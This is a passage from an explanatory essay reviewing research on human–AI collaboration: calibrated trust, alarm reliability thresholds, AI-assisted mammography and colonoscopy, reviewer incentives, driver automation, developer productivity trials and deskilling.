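Stanford researchers improved people's decisions by exaggerating an AI's confidence in its advice, as Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes. Participants answered either-or questions about paintings, sarcasm, landmarks and census data, then saw an AI's answer with a confidence level and could revise their own. They mostly ignored advice given with 60% to 70% confidence. When the researchers exaggerated the confidence, for example by showing 70% as 80%, accuracy rose by between 2% and 6% across the four tasks. The exaggeration led some people into errors, but it helped overall because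 people followed the AI more often and it was better than they were at these tasks.

When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Persuading people to switch to the AI's answer more often, without helping them judge when to switch, therefore helps only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements. In the knee study described earlier, the AI was right in 284 of 507 disagreements, or 56%, so radiologists there would have gained slightly from trusting it more. Encouraging more trust would make staff less accurate if they are right in most of their disagreements with the AI.

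Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for cases where people could correct a stronger model. They collected 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception, and used 1,586 of them to combine answers. On the test portion of those 1,586, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between them by their stated confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

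Xu and colleagues then took the 191 questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so most of the gain came from adopting its correct answers. Wrong suggestions did them no measurable harm, probably because people who are right 28% of the time have few correct answers to give up. Radiologists who grade four mammograms in five correctly have many more.

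### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

An alarm system gives advice both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Human-factors researchers call responding to its alarms "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce compliance because people learn to respond slowly or not at all (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses reduce reliance because people learn to keep watching for themselves, which takes attention from their other work.

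Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Half of the 80 trials had a real failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One of these alarms gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, and the other missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

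| | No aid | Perfect alarm | False alarms, no misses | Misses, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal trials (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure when the alarm sounded correctly | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The effects of misses matched the theory's predictions. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to its rare alarms as quickly as students with a perfect alarm. They did worse than that group on the joystick task because they kept checking the gauge when the alarm was silent. On the gauge task, they did not do significantly worse than students with no aid.

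False alarms did more damage. Students who received them were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid, and took more than twice as long. They accepted about a third of the false alarms and double-checked the correct ones, so false alarms had damaged compliance, the response to an alarm when it sounds. They had also damaged reliance, the trust that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. These students did worse than unaided students on the joystick task even in the seconds before any alarm, which suggests they were watching the gauge although their alarm never missed a failure.

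Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people conclude that the whole system is unreliable and stop distinguishing between its errors. Frequent alarms may also be distracting. The ideal user in the theorem about free information would have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded and then checked it.

False alarms are not always worse than missed events. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed alarms about 25% less often when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their trust in silence fell by as much when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. In related experiments in a simulated chemical plant, people ignored far fewer alarms if they could check whether each one was true, but they began ignoring alarms again when the researchers gave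 them more to do.

Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies estimates that people switch from checking an aid to following it blindly when about 70% of its alarms are correct, or when it is right about 60% of the times it gives no alarm. These thresholds describe behaviour, and people may start following an aid well before or well after the point where doing so improves their results.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

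Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gives the best-known estimate of the reliability below which an aid tends to harm performance, about 70%. Reliability here means the share of all cases, both alarms and silences, that the aid gets right.

In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70% figure. By their account, 16 studies met four criteria. Each compared an imperfect aid with no aid and reported enough to calculate the aid's reliability, and its users could see all the raw data that the aid used and knew that the aid could err. Wickens and Dixon scored each of the 35 comparisons from these studies as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 otherwise, with 2 or −2 for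 a few extreme results. A straight line fitted to the scores against reliability crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

This method discards the size of each effect. It also treats a large effect in a small study as no effect if it misses statistical significance. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. They dropped seven studies, mostly because the comparison with unaided performance was missing or inadequate, and added three. The new line was:

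effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated effect crosses zero at 65% reliability, but resampling the data gave an interval from 39% to 72% for that threshold. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in effects. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group using similar simulated flight tasks, one of which was the published version of the gauge experiment. Every other aid was at least neutral, so without those two studies there is no threshold to estimate.

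Some of the results they collected show how little reliability alone determines:

| Task | Aid's reliability | Other tasks at the same time | Effect compared with no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, aid prone to false alarms | 60% | Yes | −2.37 and −2.23 |
| Simulated drone control | 64% | Yes | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Air traffic control, aid prone to misses | 67% | Yes | +0.07 |
| Artificial visual search | 67% | No | +2.89 and +3.23 |
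| Baggage screening | 78% | No | +0.61 to +2.46 |
| Simulated drone control | 80% | Yes | −0.33 and −0.02 |

Aids with nearly the same reliability greatly improved performance in some comparisons and greatly worsened it in others. The aid helped in every comparison where people had only one task. This suggests that the harm comes largely from divided attention, although the evidence cannot rule out that the pattern reflects how one laboratory designs its experiments.

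Reliability is also a poor measure when bad cases are rare. The office detector from earlier is right on 9,495 of 10,000 cases, making it 95% reliable, yet 85% of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% reliable on the same cases.

A real example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that across 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert in 83% of the stays without sepsis, and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Those rates imply that about 7% of the stays involved sepsis and that the model was right about 80% of the time. That is above the 70% line, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right about 93% of the time. The evaluation did not measure whether patients were worse off, but the 70% rule would not have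 revealed that risk.

Rein and colleagues met the same problem with the Conflict Probe, a tool that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above 72%, the top of their interval, when they gave it credit for not warning about many pairs of aircraft that were never in danger, and below 39%, the bottom, when they left those pairs out of the calculation.

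In the earlier formulas, the threshold also depends on how good the people are alone, how much of the AI's evidence they already have, and how the harm of a false alarm compares with that of a miss. The 70% figure is at best an average over laboratory tasks in which people could check the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes.

### Two generations of mammography software

Radiologists have used software to help read mammograms since the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, based on promising studies with test sets. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes conflicting findings on whether this computer-aided detection (CAD) helped. In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton found that it did not improve accuracy, but in 2008 Gromet's group found that it made a single reader more sensitive, with only a small increase in recalls for further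 tests.

Fenton's team compared 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which installed the software between 1998 and 2002. The biopsy rate at those seven rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. The team estimated that the software led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. Even ignoring the biopsies, using the software would be worthwhile only if the harm of a recall were less than about 0.6% of the benefit of finding a cancer.

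The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading with a newer system or to the standard practice of two radiologists reading every mammogram. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group. The table compares each programme either before and after it adopted the software or without and with it. The two studies defined sensitivity differently, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

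| | American facilities, before and after CAD | MASAI, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.15 → 4.20 | 5.0 → 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% (not significant) | 73.8% → 80.5% |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| Share of women recalled | 10.1% → 13.2% | 2.0% → 2.2% (interim analysis) |
| Reading workload | Not measured | Down 44% |

The tools differed greatly. The older software put up to four marks on the average mammogram, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with images because a radiologist can easily check a marked spot, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. But the older software's marks were also easy to check, so the problem was probably that so few of them marked a real cancer.

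The workflows also differed. American facilities generally added the software to the work of one radiologist. In MASAI, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share read by one radiologist at about 90%. The scores therefore shifted radiologists' effort from low-risk to high-risk women, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

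Better software can help without a new workflow. AI-STREAM, a Korean study that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes, kept the American arrangement of one radiologist with software support. It found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. The German PRAIM study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000, while recalls stayed about the same. AI-STREAM compared readings of the same women's mammograms with and without AI, but PRAIM compared different groups of women without randomly assigning them, so differences between the groups may explain part of its gain.

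The MASAI result seems hard to reconcile with the eye-tracking experiment, in which readers missed far more of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Cancers missed for this reason should appear later as interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the interval cancer rate was no worse with AI-supported reading than with standard reading, and Sánchez gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but its other effects more than made up for those misses.

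Detecting more cancers can also mean finding some that would never have caused harm. After the American facilities adopted CAD, they found more cancers confined to the milk ducts and fewer invasive ones, though neither change was statistically significant. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

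### Do the usual remedies work?

Designers often add explanations so that people can judge whether the AI is right. Schoeffer and colleagues report that in most studies explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, although one line of work on detecting deception found that they can. Several studies found that explanations raised or lowered how often people followed the AI, regardless of whether it was right.

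An explanation that makes people follow an AI more often, whether or not it is right, can look like an improvement. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person follows it on 70 of them without being able to tell which ones it got right. She will be right on 62 cases, 56 by following good advice and 6 by overriding bad advice. If an explanation persuades her to follow the AI on 90 cases, she will be right on 74, though she is no better at spotting its errors. On unusual cases where the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower her accuracy from 46% to 42%. An evaluation should therefore report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

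In the Ohio State study, the annotations pointed to the data that mattered for each patient, and sometimes those data contradicted the AI's prediction. The annotations had little effect. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever influence they had.

Training also has a weak record, though few people have tested it properly. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, and others could consult suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. The trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm, because every physician had taken it. It also does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI advice, because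 both groups had it.

Telling people how reliable an aid is can help if they learn how likely an alert is to be right. Schuler describes an experiment in which people who knew what share of a combat-identification aid's alerts were right relied on it more appropriately than people who did not. In another experiment, telling people the aid's hit rate and how often it was correctly silent did not help. The chance that a given alarm is true also depends on the base rate, and few people can work it out. When 48 physicians tried to calculate the chance of disease after a positive test, they succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of patients. Staff in the office would probably understand "90 of the last 585 alarms were right" better than a sensitivity and a false-positive rate.

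Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's should guard against over-reliance, since they then have an answer to defend. Consistent with this, clinicians in all seven of Campagner and colleagues' datasets answered first and did better with the AI. The drawback is more under-reliance, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer. Under-reliance also appeared in four of the seven datasets, and the Stanford participants, who answered first too, ignored good advice until the researchers exaggerated its confidence. Neither set of studies randomly assigned people to answer before or after seeing the AI's advice, so they cannot show how large either effect is.

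Screening programmes can apply the same idea without relying on individual discipline. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. An examination with a high AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, enough to show that this pairing was no worse. A low AI score could not make the radiologist less careful with a particular image, because she had not seen the score. Only the conference had to decide how much weight to give the AI, and only on examinations that a radiologist or the AI had flagged.

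## Less checking when the AI is usually right

Checking an AI system's output takes effort, and that effort finds fewer errors as the AI improves. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong in 15% of cases, a reviewer finds one error for every 33 minutes of checking, on average. At an error rate of 5% she needs 100 minutes, and at 0.1% she needs more than 83 hours. She therefore has a reason to check less as the AI improves, even if she has no automation bias and knows its exact error rate.

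### How much checking is enough

Suppose reviewers start from the AI's answer and either catch an error or let it through. Then:

team error = AI's error rate × share of its errors that checking misses

If people working alone are wrong in 10% of cases and the AI is wrong in 15%, reviewers must catch a third of the AI's errors for the organisation to make no more mistakes than it did without the AI. In general, the share they must catch is 1 − (people's error rate ÷ AI's error rate).

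The formula assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they did so for 2% of the AI's right answers, they would add 1.7 percentage points of error and would have to catch about 45% of the AI's errors.

If staff are wrong in 10% of cases and an AI is wrong in 5%, using the AI halves the error rate even if nobody checks its output. The organisation can still lose if the AI's errors are more costly. Suppose staff handling 10,000 cases make 1,000 errors costing €100 each, or €100,000 in total. The AI makes only 500 errors, but ten of them cost €20,000 each and the rest cost €100 each, for a total of €249,000. Reviewers would have to catch at least eight of those ten to bring the cost below the staff's, which would be hard because only one case in a thousand contains such an error.

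### Better AI, less effort

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same formula for a reviewer who chooses how hard to check. In a simple case of the model, the share of errors she catches equals her effort, the cost of effort is proportional to its square, and she earns a fixed reward for each right answer. Extra effort improves the answer only when the AI is wrong, so she chooses effort in proportion to the AI's error rate. The table assumes a reward at which the share of errors she catches is twice the AI's error rate.

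| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 8.0% |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.0% |

Improving the AI from 40% wrong to 25% wrong raises the team's error rate, because the reviewer's effort falls faster than the AI's errors do. If people alone are wrong in 10% of cases, any AI that is wrong between about 14% and 36% of the time leaves the organisation worse off than no AI. Below that range, the AI makes few enough errors that the lack of checking matters less. The range depends on the reward, but in this model improving the AI always raises the team's error rate when the reviewer catches more than half of the errors.

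Reviewers' effort depends on how accurate they think the AI is, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how misjudging its accuracy affects that effort. If the AI in the table is wrong in 15% of cases but the reviewer believes it is wrong in only 5%, she catches only 10% of its errors, and the team's error rate is 13.5%.

A person can also choose between solving a case herself and accepting the AI's answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives when a rational person accepts the answer, which can happen even if the AI is less accurate than she is. Suppose she is right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, and a correct answer is worth €10 more to her than a wrong one. Solving the case herself gains her 50 cents on average, so she accepts the AI's answer if she would give up more than 50 cents to avoid the work. If each error costs her employer €1,000, the employer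 then loses an average of €50 per case from the extra errors.

### Why an organisation might prefer a weaker AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that wants its staff to keep making an effort. A worker and an AI both search for a good option, and the AI finds the organisation's favourite with probability E. The worker decides how hard to search before she knows whether the AI will find anything. If the organisation uses the AI's choice whenever there is one, her effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she searches less hard as E rises.

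With the simplest cost of effort in the paper, the worker finds her own favourite option with probability 1 − E. Suppose that option is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the AI's choice. The organisation's payoff, as a fraction of the best possible, is then:

payoff = E + 0.8 × (1 − E)²

Without an AI, the payoff is 0.80. An AI that succeeds half the time lowers it to 0.70, one that succeeds 75% of the time breaks even, and one that succeeds 90% of the time raises it to 0.91. If the worker has the final say instead, the AI is worth having only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time.

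An organisation stuck below the break-even point might therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or none. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which an organisation biases towards options the worker dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them. Their argument is purely theoretical and depends on the worker's effort responding strongly to the AI. With this cost of effort, a better AI always helps if the worker's favourite option is worth at most half as much as the AI's.

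The loss also depends on when staff learn which cases the AI has left unsettled. In the basic model, the AI never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. If staff could see the unsettled cases before they started work, they could put their full effort into those, and the loss would disappear. The problem therefore remains with an AI that makes unannounced errors, but not with one that reliably flags the cases it cannot handle.

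### The price of vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a related problem the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation that pays reviewers for correct answers gives them little reason to check a nearly perfect AI, since they would be paid almost as much for approving everything. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by delaying adoption of the AI, relying on it without human review, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

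Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. Cutting that rate from 15% to 0.1% multiplies the payment by about 150. More elaborate pay rules can slow this growth, but under any rule that rewards accuracy alone, the payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero, so it does not cover a professional who could lose her licence over a missed error.

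One proposed remedy is for the organisation to plant errors in the AI's output on a small share of cases whose right answers it already knows, and to pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. Her incentive to check then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, even if the AI itself rarely fails.

In the simple case above, suppose one unit of money is twice the cost of checking a case with full effort. To keep a reviewer catching half the errors, the organisation must pay 10 units per right answer when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and 500 units when it is wrong in 0.1%. If the organisation instead plants errors in 5% of cases, a bonus of 10 units per planted error caught is enough at either error rate, and costs an average of a quarter of a unit per case. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

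Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If an AI is wrong in half of one recognisable tenth of cases and never wrong elsewhere, its overall error rate is 5%, but a reviewer who checks only that tenth finds errors in half the cases they check. If the same number of errors could be anywhere, the reviewer would find them in only about 5% of the cases checked.

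### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability. He asked the recruiters to select on that ability alone, so he could check every decision against a test score. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The results below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

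| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, weighted by the recruiter's confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters did no worse with either imperfect AI than with no AI. The weaker AI improved their accuracy by 3.1 points, which was statistically significant, and the stronger one by 2.1 points, which was not. The paper's main finding, that recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the stronger one, holds only for the confidence-weighted score, and only narrowly (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The one-point difference in the share of correct decisions could easily be chance (p of about 0.5). There is firmer evidence that recruiters put in more effort with the weaker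 AI, spending about ten seconds longer on each application.

Popular accounts have overstated the result. Dell'Acqua's figures do not support the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI.

Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. The stronger AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, over ten points more often than the recruiters who used it. The recruiters made about 26 wrong decisions in every 100, and missing all of the AI's errors would explain only 15 of them. They therefore overruled the AI when it was right in at least 11 of every 100 cases. Less effort may have reduced their accuracy somewhat, but their larger problem was the under-reliance described earlier.

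Collins also points out that the instructions described the stronger AI more favorably, for example by saying it had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well". The experiment therefore cannot show whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or to the praise.

### Drivers who must watch

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has studied how drivers use these systems and how often those drivers crash.

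Drivers pay less attention when using partial driving automation. In a survey of 600 regular users, reported by CBT News, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users and 42% of Tesla Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study in which drivers were much more likely to eat or check their phones while using Volvo's system. Some learned to satisfy its attention reminders while doing so.

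A system's design affects how willing drivers are to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to systems that let them share the steering were more willing to intervene than drivers whose systems switch off when they steer. But CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that when IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 systems, it rated only one acceptable and two marginal, and gave the other 11 its lowest rating.

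Partial automation would be worse than nothing if drivers' reduced attention caused more crashes than the system prevented. The right baseline is the same car with emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features but without partial automation. Against that baseline, IIHS (2024) found little evidence of an effect in either direction. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce claims further. BMW's system also added no significant benefit.

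Police reports looked more favourable to ProPILOT Assist, but the system may not have caused the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for those with only warning and braking. The apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have better headlights, which may explain part of the difference. The data do not show whether drivers had the system on when they crashed, and the cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could be better or worse.

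Regulators' records count crashes but don't show how many would have happened without driver assistance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) lists three more reports of fatal crashes from the agency's partly redacted filings. A system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it. In one fatal case, federal investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). To tell whether the system makes driving more dangerous, regulators would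 need crash rates per mile with and without it, on similar roads.

Fully driverless cars do not depend on a watching human. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. Waymo's vehicles differ from a privately owned Tesla or Nissan in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the driver. The result still fits the simple model, in which an AI that is much better than people beats them without being checked, at least on average.

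### When checking costs more than the AI saves

People who do check carefully can lose more time than the AI saves them. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, and prompting the AI and checking its answer takes r hours. If the answer is usable with probability s, and otherwise the person does the task by hand, the expected time is r + (1 − s)T. Trying the AI saves time on average only if r is less than s × T. If 40% of its answers are usable, prompting and checking must take less than 40% of the time the task takes by hand.

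METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of this kind of work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

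The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects well, so the AI had less to add.

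Developers could ignore the AI on any task, so by the theorem about free information it should not have slowed them down. They probably kept using it because they mistakenly believed it was saving them time. An organisation that asks its staff whether a tool helps could therefore get the wrong answer.

METR (2026) followed up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers the results very weak evidence and probably an underestimate of the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR believes AI probably sped up developers more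 in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured.

A tool that speeds up individual developers can still leave their colleagues with more checking to do. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams' work. Individual output rose, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A trial that times only the person writing the code could therefore miss much of the extra reviewing and the harm from bugs and incidents. The growth rates don't show that the teams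 were worse off, though, because a large percentage increase in a rare problem may matter less than a small increase in output.

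## Loss of skill and of a working fallback

Every AI system is sometimes unusable because its servers fail, its supplier withdraws it, or a case falls outside what it can handle. People then have to do the work without it, and those people and their procedures are the organisation's fallback. If the fallback has become worse than the way the organisation worked before it adopted the AI, the losses during these periods can exceed the gains from using the AI the rest of the time.

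A fallback can decline in three ways. Staff may lose a skill they once had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* attributes this to people practising less on their own. New staff may never acquire the skill, a danger that *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* describes for early-career physicians. An organisation may also cut staff, drop its manual procedures or stop rehearsing them, and so lose its fallback even if everyone in it stays as skilled as before.

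Researchers can measure lost skill by testing the same people without the AI before and after they have worked with it. They can measure skill that newcomers never acquired by comparing those who trained with the AI to those who trained without it. Neither test would detect a shortage of staff. In the Swedish MASAI trial described earlier, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a screening programme cut its radiologists by the same proportion and the AI then failed, it could return to double reading for only 56% of the women, even if each radiologist read as well as before.

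### How much absence an organisation can afford

Let A be the organisation's performance on cases it handles with the AI, U its performance before it had the AI, and F its unassisted performance now that skills or staff have declined. If the AI is absent for a share *q* of cases, deployment is worse than nothing when:

(1 − *q*) × A + *q* × F < U

Solving for *q* gives the break-even condition:

*q* > (A − U) ÷ (A − F)

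The numerator is the gain on each case handled with the AI, and the denominator is that gain plus the drop in unassisted performance.

In the office from earlier, the reviewers caught 80 of 100 bad cases and the detector caught 90. Suppose the office adopts the detector and keeps half its reviewers. When the detector is down, they can read half the files and so catch 40 bad cases. Counting only bad cases caught, the office is worse off than before if the detector is down for more than 20% of cases. If it keeps no reviewers, the limit is 11%.

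Few outages last that long. If a system is down for 1% of cases, or three to four days a year, the losses outweigh its benefit only if each case during an outage loses more than 99 times as much as each ordinary case gains. That is possible where one missed case can be a disaster, since the formula counts every case equally. Otherwise, the condition matters mostly for organisations where staff routinely work without the AI, for example because only some sites have it or staff also work elsewhere.

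### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, for which AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and from then on switched it on or off according to the date. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

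Before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, below the old rate. Across all 1,382 examinations after the change, the rate was 24.0%. On these figures, the centres would have done worse than before however often they used the AI. If the detection rate with the AI on had been 30%, they would still have done worse than before once the AI was absent for more than about 21% of examinations (1.6 ÷ 7.6).

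The break-even point depends heavily on how much the AI helps. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the average detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. With that 8-point gain and the Polish fall of 6 points, the AI could be absent for up to 57% of examinations before the centres did worse than if they had never adopted it.

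Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstate the gain from AI. If the doctors in a control group use AI on other days and have become worse without it, the trial compares AI with a lower standard. In the Polish centres' second period, examinations with AI did 2.9 points better than those without it, a difference small enough to be chance, but 3.1 points worse than examinations the previous autumn. Zhou replies that nobody can tell whether this happened in the published trials without checking whether the doctors in each control group had used AI.

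### Did the doctors lose skill?

The Polish study compares two periods, so other changes between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

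The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second included more men, who have more adenomas than women, but were slightly younger, which lowers the rate. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Zhou warns that other differences probably remain, and that it is unclear from the paper whether every patient examined without AI in the second period had been randomly assigned.

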